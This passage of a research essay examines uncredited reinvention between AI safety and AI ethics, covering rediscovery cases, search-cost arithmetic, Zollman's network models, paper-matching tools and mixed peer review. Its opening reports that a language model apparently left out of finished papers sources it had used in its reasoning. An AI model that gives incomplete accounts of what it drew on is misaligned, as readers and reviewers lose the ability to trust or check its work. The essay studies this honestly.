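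One of the two papers, about charged particles moving at close to the speed of light, doesn't cite work by Cheverry and Ibrahim that its summary cites six times. The other, about spin glasses (disordered magnetic systems), omits two works that its summary names. In both cases the earlier work had come up during the model's reasoning, so a failure to find it can't explain the omission. For seven of the other eight groups with a missing predecessor, Xie had no summary to check.

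These findings are provisional. Nobody has independently validated Claude's comparisons, and Claude based some on its existing knowledge instead of a new search. At least one table entry seems wrong, because it lists a work by Tanaka as uncited although Xie says elsewhere that the paper acknowledges it. An earlier work can also be similar without containing the same idea. Xie thinks the particle paper uses Cheverry and Ibrahim's idea in a new way, so the two would match only partially.

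The two omissions suggest that an author with no career or rivals can still leave out of the finished paper a source it used in its reasoning. The cause could be a habit learned from human papers, or a final write-up based only on the finished proof, and the summaries don't show which. We also can't infer from them why safety and ethics researchers leave things out, since people have motives and memories that a model may lack. Testing those researchers' papers in a similar way would require notes or early drafts, which hardly anyone publishes.

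## What does reinvention cost, and can it help?

Researchers who reinvent a concept may waste time, repeat mistakes that others have corrected and deprive the earlier authors of credit. If AI safety and AI ethics researchers use different measures, nobody can combine their results, and a government that consults only one group gets incomplete advice. The two main studies of the divide between the fields measured none of these harms. Reinvention can also help, since a second group that works alone may confirm a result or find a better way to state it. But this benefit comes from working independently, and authors still get it if they cite the earlier work afterwards.

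### An old formula under a new name

A small example from medicine shows several drawbacks of reinvention. *A mathematical model for the determination of total area under glucose tolerance* (Tai, 1994) proposed a way to calculate the area under a curve of blood sugar over time, which shows how well the body handles sugar. Suppose the reading is 90 at first and 150 half an hour later. Tai's method divides the area between the readings into a rectangle (30 × 90 = 2,700) and a triangle (½ × 30 × 60 = 900), then adds them to get 3,600. The trapezoidal rule, which students learn in calculus and Babylonian astronomers were using before 50 BCE, gives the same total by multiplying the 30 minutes by the average reading, 120.

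Tai said she worked out the method independently in 1981, in a session with her statistical adviser. Her colleagues were already calling it "Tai's formula" and wanted something to cite. Her account makes this a much clearer reinvention than any of the AI cases, where we know little about what the later authors had read.

The reinvention probably wasted a few hours, and because the method works, it's unlikely that any patient was harmed. But the paper contained a mistake that a textbook might have prevented. One of several letters to the journal pointed out that Tai had treated a count of the squares under the curve as the true area, when it is only another estimate.

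The misplaced credit has lasted longest. By March 2025 Tai's paper had more than 500 citations, though some presumably mention it as a curiosity. *Environmental Enrichment Prevents Gut Dysbiosis Progression and Enhances Glucose Metabolism*, a 2024 study of mice, credits Tai with a formula that is the trapezoidal rule written out. Another 2024 study, *The relationship between heart rate variability and glucose clearance*, justifies choosing Tai's formula on the grounds that it works when the readings are unevenly spaced, which is also true of the trapezoidal rule.

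Such cases are old and common. Simkin and Roychowdhury list eight ideas from their corner of mathematics and physics that people discovered more than once:

| Idea | Discovered | First rediscovered | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching process | Bienaymé and Cournot, 1845–47 | Galton and Watson, 1873–75 | About 28 |
| Urn model | Markov, 1907 | Eggenberger and Pólya, 1923 | 16 |
| Power law of word frequencies | Estoup, before 1916 | Condon, 1928 | More than 12 |
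| Yule's process | Yule, 1925 | Fermi, 1949 | 24 |
| Random graph | Flory, 1941 | Erdős and Rényi, 1960 | 19 |
| Champernowne's process | Champernowne, 1953 | Levy and Solomon, 1996 | 43 |
| Simon's process | Simon, 1955 | Günter and colleagues, 1992 | 37 |
| Power law of citations | Price, 1965 | Silagadze, 1997 | 32 |

A branching process describes how a line of descent grows or dies out when each member has a random number of offspring. People working on problems as different as surnames, polymers and nuclear chain reactions rediscovered it at least six times. Simkin and Roychowdhury picked an area they knew was full of rediscoveries, so their list can't show how often rediscovery happens in science as a whole. But in every row of the list, more than a decade passed before the first rediscovery. The safety and ethics papers in the earlier cases mostly appeared within a few years of each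 other, when anyone could search for them online.

### What has anyone measured?

**Duplicated labour** can waste the second group's time and also leave it with a worse result. In 2005 a group of physicists modelled a network in which nodes merge while new ones appear. Their simulations suggested that the number of links per node follows a power law, but they gave no exact solution. Simkin and Roychowdhury point out that the problem is very similar to one Marian Smoluchowski studied in 1916, about particles that collide in a liquid and stick together. Using methods others had developed for the older problem, they showed that the share of nodes with k links falls off as k to the power −3/2. Two other researchers, who were studying bank mergers, had cited and used the older theory.

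To measure how much work safety and ethics researchers duplicate, someone would need a list of concepts that really are the same in both fields, and an estimate of the time each later team could have saved by using the earlier work. Published papers don't record how many hours the work took, and Roytburg and Miller's counts of collaborations don't provide the list or the estimate.

Repeated mistakes can be more harmful, because they may hurt patients or defendants instead of researchers. Fairness researchers had learned that gender bias can remain in a word embedding after it seems to have been removed, and that employers can avoid an audit by deciding that the law doesn't cover them. People who don't know these lessons may have to learn them again. One could count the papers that make an error after another field has published the correction, but experts would first have to agree on which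 errors are the same.

**Lost credit** is the easiest harm to measure, though only partly. McCain's study of evolutionarily stable strategies counted articles that cite none of the original publications, and a similar count is possible for any concept with a known source. Such a count wouldn't show whether anyone lost a job or a grant because of the missing citations. We also don't know whether safety or ethics researchers lose more credit to the other side.

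**Being unable to pool results** matters most when experiments are small. Suppose a safety team and an ethics team test the same fix for a faulty model, and in each team's experiment the failures drop from 20 in 100 trials to 12 in 100. If the fix did nothing, a difference this large would occur about 12 per cent of the time, so neither result is very convincing. Together, the teams have 40 failures in 200 trials without the fix and 24 in 200 with it, and the figure drops to about 3 per cent. But if one team counts wrong answers and the other measures the gap in accuracy between two groups of people, nobody can combine their results this way. The studies of the divide don't show how often this happens.

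**Partial advice to governments** is the harm that Roytburg and Miller stress. They write that policy frameworks increasingly mirror the split between the fields, but this can't be tested with co-authorship data. They give a useful example of what each side might leave out. Ethics researchers study accountability, including who is legally responsible for harm. Safety researchers study scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise systems whose work is too complex to check directly. A government that heard only from ethics researchers might punish people for errors they couldn't have caught, while one that heard only from safety researchers might leave victims with nobody to sue.

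Someone could check whether this happens by comparing the advice legislators received with the laws they passed. Even then, a gap in a law might have other causes, such as lobbying or an existing law that already covers the problem.

### When is a search worth the time?

A researcher can compare the cost of a literature search with what it might save. The search is worth its cost if

hours spent searching < chance of a match × hours the match would save

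Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project will take 400 hours and there is a 5 per cent chance that researchers in another field have already done it. A thorough search takes 6 hours and saves 0.05 × 400 = 20 hours on average. For a project and search of these lengths, searching saves more time than it takes, on average, whenever the chance of a match is above 1.5 per cent.

A search can also miss an existing match. If this one has only a 50 per cent chance of finding a match that exists, it saves 10 hours on average, which is still more than the 6 it takes. If it finds nothing, the chance that a match exists drops from 5 to about 2.6 per cent. A second search that is just as likely to miss would then save about 5 hours on average and take another 6, so the researcher should stop.

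This calculation includes only her own time. If the missing reference would also waste ten minutes for each of 500 later readers, finding a match would save another 83 hours. The second search would then save slightly more than 6 hours, barely enough to make it worth doing. Researchers who think only of their own projects will therefore search less than would be best for everyone.

The choice of search words can matter as much as the hours spent searching. Simkin and Roychowdhury wanted to know who had first connected random graphs with branching processes. They asked someone who had written a book on the subject, and two referrals later they were told of a 1990 paper by Richard Karp. Karp replied that he might have been the first. They then found a 1985 paper by searching the web with slightly different words. They concluded that trying several search phrases works better than asking experts.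 One case is weak evidence for that, and they already knew the names of both ideas, which someone about to reinvent a concept usually does not.

### What a second discovery can add

Independent work can make a result more credible. Suppose we think a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a study of it gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. If one study supports the claim, we should be 80 per cent confident in it. If a second, independent study also supports it, we should be 94 per cent confident, because two such studies are much less likely to both be wrong. If the second study uses the same flawed data as the first, we should stay at 80 per cent. It helps if the two studies use different methods, because they are then less likely to go wrong in the same way.

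A proof needs this kind of support less, since other people can check each step. But a second group may state the result differently, and this can open up new methods. The link between random graphs and branching processes is a good example. In a random graph, chance decides which points have links between them. If we start at one point and follow its links outwards, the newly reached points are like children, their links lead to grandchildren, and so on. For a very large graph, the chance p that a point belongs to only a small cluster therefore equals the chance that a family dies out, which satisfies

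p = e^(λ(p − 1))

where λ is the average number of links per point. With λ = 1.5, p is about 0.42, so 58 per cent of the points belong to one giant cluster.

Researchers working on separate problems developed the two ideas, and each was useful by itself. But nobody could use the theory of family extinction to find the size of the cluster until someone connected them. Two formulations of one problem, one from AI safety and one from AI ethics, could help in the same way, but only if somebody notices that the problem is the same.

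### Can scientists share too much?

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman goes further and argues that a group of scientists can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results. In his example, four medical researchers choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better, so only those who favor the new one produce evidence about it.

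The new treatment is in fact better, but C and D, the two who try it, both get an unlucky result. Each result has a probability of 40 per cent if the new treatment is better and 60 per cent if it is worse. The table shows how confident each researcher would be that the new treatment is better:

| Researcher | At the start | After one unlucky result | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 25% | 18% |
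| B | 49% | 39% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 41% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 56% | 46% |

If the four share all their results, they all end up less than 50 per cent confident in the new treatment. Nobody tries it again, so they get no new evidence that could change their minds. The chance of two unfavourable results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If D had seen only her own result, she would still have been 56 per cent confident and would have run another trial, with a 60 per cent chance of a favourable result.

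Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each network. In one network, the researchers form a ring and see only their two neighbours' results. Another, the wheel, is the same ring with one member also connected to everyone. In the third, everyone sees everyone's results. The ring found the better treatment most often. The fully connected group found it least often but was much faster.

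He also tested every possible network of three to six people. A network's density, the share of possible links it contained, predicted its success better than any other common measure of its structure. Among networks of six, success rates ranged from roughly 80 to 90 per cent, while the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. Unlucky results spread quickly in a dense network, and about four times as many people changed treatment after disappointing results in the fully connected group of six as in the most reliable one. If the old treatment is better, every network eventually settles on it, and more links only make that happen sooner.

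Zollman reported that the order of the three networks stayed the same when he changed the number of treatments or the difference between them. But Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) showed that fewer links help only for some settings of the model's parameters, so they question whether we can learn much from such models about real scientific communities.

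Zollman's own later version of the model helps explain why the settings matter. In it, the better method succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the worse one 49.9 per cent, and each experiment consists of 1,000 attempts. The methods average 500 and 499 successes, but luck typically moves each result by about 16, so misleading results are almost as common as correct ones. If the success rates were 50 and 40 per cent, the averages would be 500 and 400, so misleading comparisons would be very rare and it would matter much less who heard about them.

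The later version also reverses the ranking of the networks when scientists start with very strong beliefs. In groups of seven, the fully connected network then did best by far. Stubborn scientists don't abandon a method after one bad result, so they lose little by sharing everything, and they need a lot of evidence before they agree. When stubborn scientists also saw few results, they often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. A temporary variety of approaches helps, and either isolation or stubbornness can preserve it. Many safety and ethics researchers seem to hold strong views and read little of each other's work, the combination that did badly in the model.

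The model's best-known historical example is peptic ulcers. In 1954 a doctor named Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria in it, because the stain he used doesn't show them well. According to Zollman, most researchers then gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and three decades passed before Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it. They won a Nobel Prize for this in 2005. Other philosophers have since disputed how much Palmer's study mattered, and they suspect that clear cases of harm from sharing results may be hard to find.

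### Working alone and citing afterwards

Even where Zollman's effect occurs, it doesn't justify leaving out a reference. The scientists in his model benefit from partial information while they are still deciding what to try. A team that works alone gets the same benefit even if it searches the literature before publishing and cites what it finds. The citations also help readers. In the example above, someone who sees only one of the two independent studies should be 80 per cent confident, and can't reach 94 per cent without learning about the other.

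The most reliable groups in the model also stayed connected. Four of the five best six-person networks had just enough links to join everyone, and Zollman warns against splitting a group in two. Two fields that never cite each other would be far more separated than he recommends.

Deciding when to search is harder, because searching at the start can save hundreds of hours but may lead the second team to copy the first team's assumptions. If the team waits until the end, it stays independent but saves no labour. For a concept such as a biased proxy, researchers lose little by reading first, because a definition doesn't need independent confirmation. For a surprising experimental result, a second team may do better to design its own test before looking closely at the first team's.

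## Which practices would reduce uncredited duplication?

Authors who never found the earlier work need to search better, but if they found it and left it out, a reviewer who knows the work needs to point out the omission. No one seems to have tested whether any of the proposed practices increases citations between AI safety and AI ethics. The evidence comes from research on related questions, such as how researchers find the papers they cite.

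*Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance* (2021) surveyed authors about how they had first learned of 12,149 of their references, allowing more than one answer for each. They had found 64 per cent through a database search, 25 per cent in another paper's reference list, 10 per cent through a colleague and 5 per cent in a presentation or class. They knew the cited author personally in 14 per cent of cases. The survey may overstate database searches, because someone who hears of a paper in conversation still has to look it up and may remember only the search.

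The works that authors knew well and that had influenced them most tended to be by people they knew, or works they had discovered through a presentation or a colleague. People go to talks on subjects they already care about, so the talk may not have caused the influence. Better searching seems the obvious way to find more of the other field's work, but personal contact may do more to get it used.

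### A search for reward hacking

Authors can search for descriptions of a problem as well as their own name for it. They can list equivalent terms in the abstract or keywords, which takes almost no effort and helps later researchers find the paper. They can also state what is new compared with the nearest work in the other field, which forces them to look for that work and gives reviewers a claim to check.

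Suppose a safety researcher is writing about reward hacking. Her draft says that an agent exploits a flaw in its reward function and gets a high return without completing the task. "Agent", "reward function" and "return" are terms from reinforcement learning, so she removes them and writes the bare problem:

> Someone can't measure what they want, so they measure something related and choose whatever scores highest. The scores keep rising after the thing they want has stopped improving.

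This fits a school or a central bank as well as a robot. She shouldn't shorten it much further, because "a measure differs from what it is supposed to measure" would describe half of statistics. Next she asks how people in other fields would describe the same trouble:

| Field | A typical complaint | Search terms |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Test scores rose but pupils' ability did not | construct validity, teaching to the test, score inflation |
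| Economics | Staff do what earns the bonus and neglect the rest | Goodhart's law, principal–agent problem, performance pay |
| Fairness | The recorded outcome is a worse guide to some people's needs | proxy, target variable, measurement bias, label bias |

The fairness complaint matches only the first sentence of her bare description of the problem, because a proxy can be unfair even if no score ever rises. She should therefore search once for work that matches the whole description and once for work that matches only the first sentence. Otherwise she will probably miss the health-care cost study.

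She then adds "machine learning" to each term and follows the reference lists of the best results. "Construct validity" should lead her to Jacobs and Wallach, who cite the cost study by Obermeyer and colleagues. After reading these works, she can write:

> Goodhart and Campbell described how measures fail when they are used as targets. Obermeyer and colleagues found a proxy that failed one group of patients even though nobody was exploiting it. We study agents that learn to exploit the gap between a measure and what it is meant to track, but we do not test whether the harm differs between groups.

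In this sentence, the searcher states what each source contributed and what her own paper leaves out. A fairness researcher could search in the opposite direction, starting from biased proxies and looking for work on "specification gaming", another name for reward hacking. The procedure depends on the searcher guessing which terms the other field uses, and she may guess wrong.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

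In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson showed that two literatures can each contain half of a discovery that nobody has made. He started with Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels narrow too much in the cold. According to *EpiphaNet*, he found a few reports that patients' blood was thicker than normal and their red cells less flexible. He then searched research on these blood properties for titles that didn't mention Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible.

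Fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's, though no paper had connected the two. According to *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature*, medical experiments confirmed the idea two years later. Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge". He went on to connect other pairs, including magnesium and migraine. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* points out that he had no medical training.

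Swanson's method, now called literature-based discovery, relies on a middle term. If one set of papers connects A with B and a separate set connects B with C, then A and C may be connected too. Swanson worked by hand from the papers' titles, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*. A program can do the same for thousands of terms, but it then has to filter the many possible connections for those that deserve attention.

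Ranking the useful links near the top turned out to be hard. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked everything indirectly linked to Raynaud's by the number of terms connecting the two, and fish oil came 1,025th. A more refined statistical measure put it 1,512th. Magnesium did better in the list for migraine, at 166th and 458th on the same two measures. Some of the links ranked above them may have been worth pursuing, but a doctor who checked the first hundred in each list would have seen neither of Swanson's discoveries.

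Literature-based discovery solves a slightly different problem from detecting reinvention. Swanson combined two facts to infer a third, whereas reinvention involves one idea that appears twice, possibly with no term in common. A term that links the two literatures can still help when both fields have borrowed from the same source. For example, searching for "Goodhart's law" could lead a safety researcher to existing studies of school tests.

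### Matching papers without their vocabulary

*Same Problem, Different Field* (Kulikowski, 2026) addresses the harder case, where the two papers share no terms. A language model describes what each paper computes without naming the field or any standard method. Instead of naming PageRank, Google's original way of ranking web pages, the model has to describe the mathematics of a random walk along links. An ordinary word-matching program then compares the descriptions. The method resembles what the safety researcher did by hand, but it covers every paper in the collection.

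He tested the method on 109 papers. Of the 5,812 possible pairs, 210 match papers from different fields that have the same underlying mathematics. His main measure is average precision, which is high when the true matches are near the top of the ranked list. If a list has two true matches, in first and fourth place, the share of correct results is 1/1 at the first match and 2/4 at the second, so the average precision is their mean, 0.75.

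The score was 0.222 when comparing the papers' abstracts and 0.513 when comparing the stripped descriptions. A random order would score about 0.04. The matching program was the same both times, so the improvement must come from the descriptions. Adding labels for features such as the type of data raised the score to 0.557. Four programs designed for scientific papers did worse on abstracts than plain word matching. Several of them were trained on citations to recognize which papers belong together, so they are poorly suited to finding papers that don't cite each other.

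Users can also require some of four labels to agree before they see a pair. The reported rates imply these numbers for the 1,000 most similar pairs:

| Labels that must agree | Pairs to read | True matches among them | True matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 183 | 27 |
| At least 2 | 516 | 142 | 68 |
| At least 3 | 160 | 85 | 125 |
| All 4 | 33 | 31 | 179 |

A researcher who has only an afternoon would choose the last row and get almost no false leads. But the program would miss 85 per cent of the matches, so she couldn't claim that nobody had done her work before.

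Kulikowski knew in advance that these 109 papers contained matches. A harder test used 501 papers, most of them unlabelled. Three language models used abstracts to judge the 30 best candidate pairs, excluding those he had planted. They accepted 8, including 3 of the top 5, and none of 30 random pairs. The models thus rejected about three in four suggestions, though they had also rejected 3 of 23 planted matches. No person had checked these verdicts, but Kulikowski did apply a method from one field to another in four cases. In one, about 60 lines of standard code estimated how fast patients clear a drug and came within 2.5 per cent of a specialised medical program's answer.

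The method could plausibly connect debiasing with steering, or feedback in policing with feedback in recommenders, because those papers contain mathematics. It doesn't cover papers without a computation, which include much of AI ethics and a good deal of AI safety, so it couldn't compare the two meanings of lock-in.

### Scores for novelty

In *Navigating Ideation Space*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) search a collection of 259,340 AI papers separately for similar problems, methods and findings. The first 30 results contained about 33 per cent of the relevant earlier work on average, compared with 28 per cent for the best existing program. Even the first 90 contained only 48 per cent.

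For this test, a language model picked out the relevant works from each paper's references and reviews. Work that neither the authors nor the reviewers had mentioned couldn't count as relevant, so the test is weak evidence about uncredited duplication. The training has a similar weakness, because the examples of related papers all cite one another and many of the unrelated examples are pairs with no connection through citations. A safety paper and an ethics paper on the same problem could easily end up in the second group, and the program would then learn to treat them as unrelated.

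The researchers also use their search to score an idea's novelty. The score is roughly 1 minus the average similarity between each part of the idea and the closest earlier work, so a search that misses close work makes an idea look more original. For example, if the similarities are 0.9 for the problem, 0.9 for the method and 0.6 for the findings, the score with equal weights is 0.2. If the search misses the paper with the similar method and the next closest has a similarity of only 0.3, the score doubles to 0.4.

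The scores had a correlation of 0.37 with experts' ratings of 93 research ideas, so they account for about 14 per cent of the variation in those ratings. GPT-5.2 reached 0.425 just by reading and judging the ideas. Experts disagree with each other about novelty, so no program could reach 1. But an author shouldn't cite such a score as evidence that her idea is new, and the papers the search returns are more useful to her than the score.

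### Letting a language model choose the references

Many authors now ask a language model to suggest references or write the related-work section. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined the references ten models gave, excluding invented ones. Depending on the model, the median reference had been cited between 359 and 1,132 times, while the median paper in the four fields studied had been cited 50 to 100 times. This comparison exaggerates the models' bias, because people also favor well-known papers, so their references would be well above the median too.

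*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) offers a fairer comparison. The researchers gave each model a random selection of 30 papers to cite from, drawn from 120 real papers. Every model repeatedly cited the same papers and left others out, even after dozens of chances to cite them. Experts given the same selections showed no comparable tendency. Search can't explain the result, because each model was given the papers directly.

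*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises earlier experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models also favoured recent papers, short titles and prestigious venues. Neglected work from another field, such as a 2019 forum post or a small workshop paper, would have little chance of being cited, even if it described the idea first. It seems safer for researchers to use a model to restate the problem and suggest search terms, as in the reward hacking example, and to choose the references themselves.

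### Reviewers from both fields

These tools don't help if an author would rather not cite what she finds. A reviewer from the other field could point out the omission, and Roytburg and Miller recommend mixed review panels for this kind of work. They also want joint conference tracks, workshops and doctoral consortia (meetings where PhD students present their research) that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. But that requirement wouldn't necessarily bring the two fields together, because a mathematician and a sociologist who both work on fairness could meet it without ever talking to a safety researcher.

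Roytburg and Miller don't test any of these proposals. Some evidence from other disciplines suggests that meetings affect citations. Mathematicians are more likely to cite a paper if they took part in the session where its author presented it, and by one estimate, presenting a paper at a conference raises its chance of being cited by five percentage points over four years. These results concern people within one discipline, who presumably find each other's talks easier to use than talks from another field.

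A conference could test mixed review with little extra effort by assigning a reviewer from the other field to a random half of its papers, then comparing the two halves' final reference lists. If 10 per cent of papers normally cite the closest work from the other field, a trial with 200 papers in each half would have about a four in five chance of detecting a rise to 20 per cent. Because reviewers see a paper only after the work is finished, mixed review would mostly restore credit and would save researchers little work.

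Mixed review could also burden the smaller field. If a conference receives 900 safety papers and 100 ethics papers, and each needs one reviewer from the other field, ethics researchers must write 900 reviews and safety researchers only 100. If each field has one reviewer for every paper it submits, that is nine extra reviews for each ethics reviewer and one for every nine safety reviewers. Conferences could reduce the load by requiring mixed review only for papers that claim to introduce a new concept. Searching two literatures thoroughly is also harder for a student or small organisation than for a large laboratory, so a reviewer who knows of a missing work should name it.

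If reviewers insist on references to the other field, some authors will add a few without reading them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would get full marks if reviewers only counted references, yet it never connects the fairness papers it cites with reward hacking. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn more generally that people may invoke the other side's concerns as rhetorical cover without changing their methods or priorities. If conferences rewarded the number of such references, groups could also agree to cite each other, which is known as a citation cartel. Reviewers would do better to ask what the nearest work in the other field found and how the new paper differs, because an author can't answer those questions with a list of references.

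### Shared conferences, tests and words

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) deliberately brings both fields together, but Roytburg and Miller note that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Attendees can spend all three days of such a conference in talks from their own field.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would rather have the two sides argue in an organised way. They suggest debates, adversarial workshops and joint red-teaming, in which researchers from both fields try to make the same system fail. They name joint PhD programmes, red-teaming consortiums and common standards for peer review as candidate institutions, but leave open which would work best. They also ask how to fund places where researchers can work together without having to promote one side. A joint PhD student who reads both literatures before choosing a topic can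 avoid duplication altogether, whereas peer review can catch it only after the work is done, but joint programmes would take years to have much effect.

Shared benchmarks would help the two fields produce results that can be combined. Roytburg and Miller suggest one that requires a model to both resist jailbreaking (prompts designed to get around its rules) and treat groups of people fairly. If a company makes its model refuse more requests, the model might block 95 per cent of jailbreaks but also refuse harmless questions from speakers of one dialect twice as often as from others. Separate tests might let the safety team report a success before anyone noticed the harm, while a joint test would show both effects at once. But a team can improve both scores without reading anything from the other field, so the benchmark would do little to increase citations between them.

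Surveys that translate between the fields could provide a common vocabulary, which would make searches easier. Success would be hard to measure from the text of papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety abstracts have become more similar to the average ethics abstract over the years, but they caution that AI writing tools may be making scientific prose more uniform in general.

A shared term can also hide differences between concepts. If a survey grouped reward hacking and biased proxies as "proxy failure", readers might assume that a safeguard against one would work for the other. Each entry in a translation survey should therefore list the differences between the concepts and keep the older names so that people can still find the older papers.

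Some disagreements will remain even when everyone uses the same words and has read the same papers. An ethics researcher may want a company to release a model's weights so that anyone can audit it for bias, while a safety researcher wants them kept secret so that nobody can remove its safeguards. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call for a formal classification of such conflicts, to show where research has to give way to political or technical negotiation. They also concede that by concentrating on shared problems they may undervalue confrontation, particularly where a compromise would weaken the rules for AI companies.
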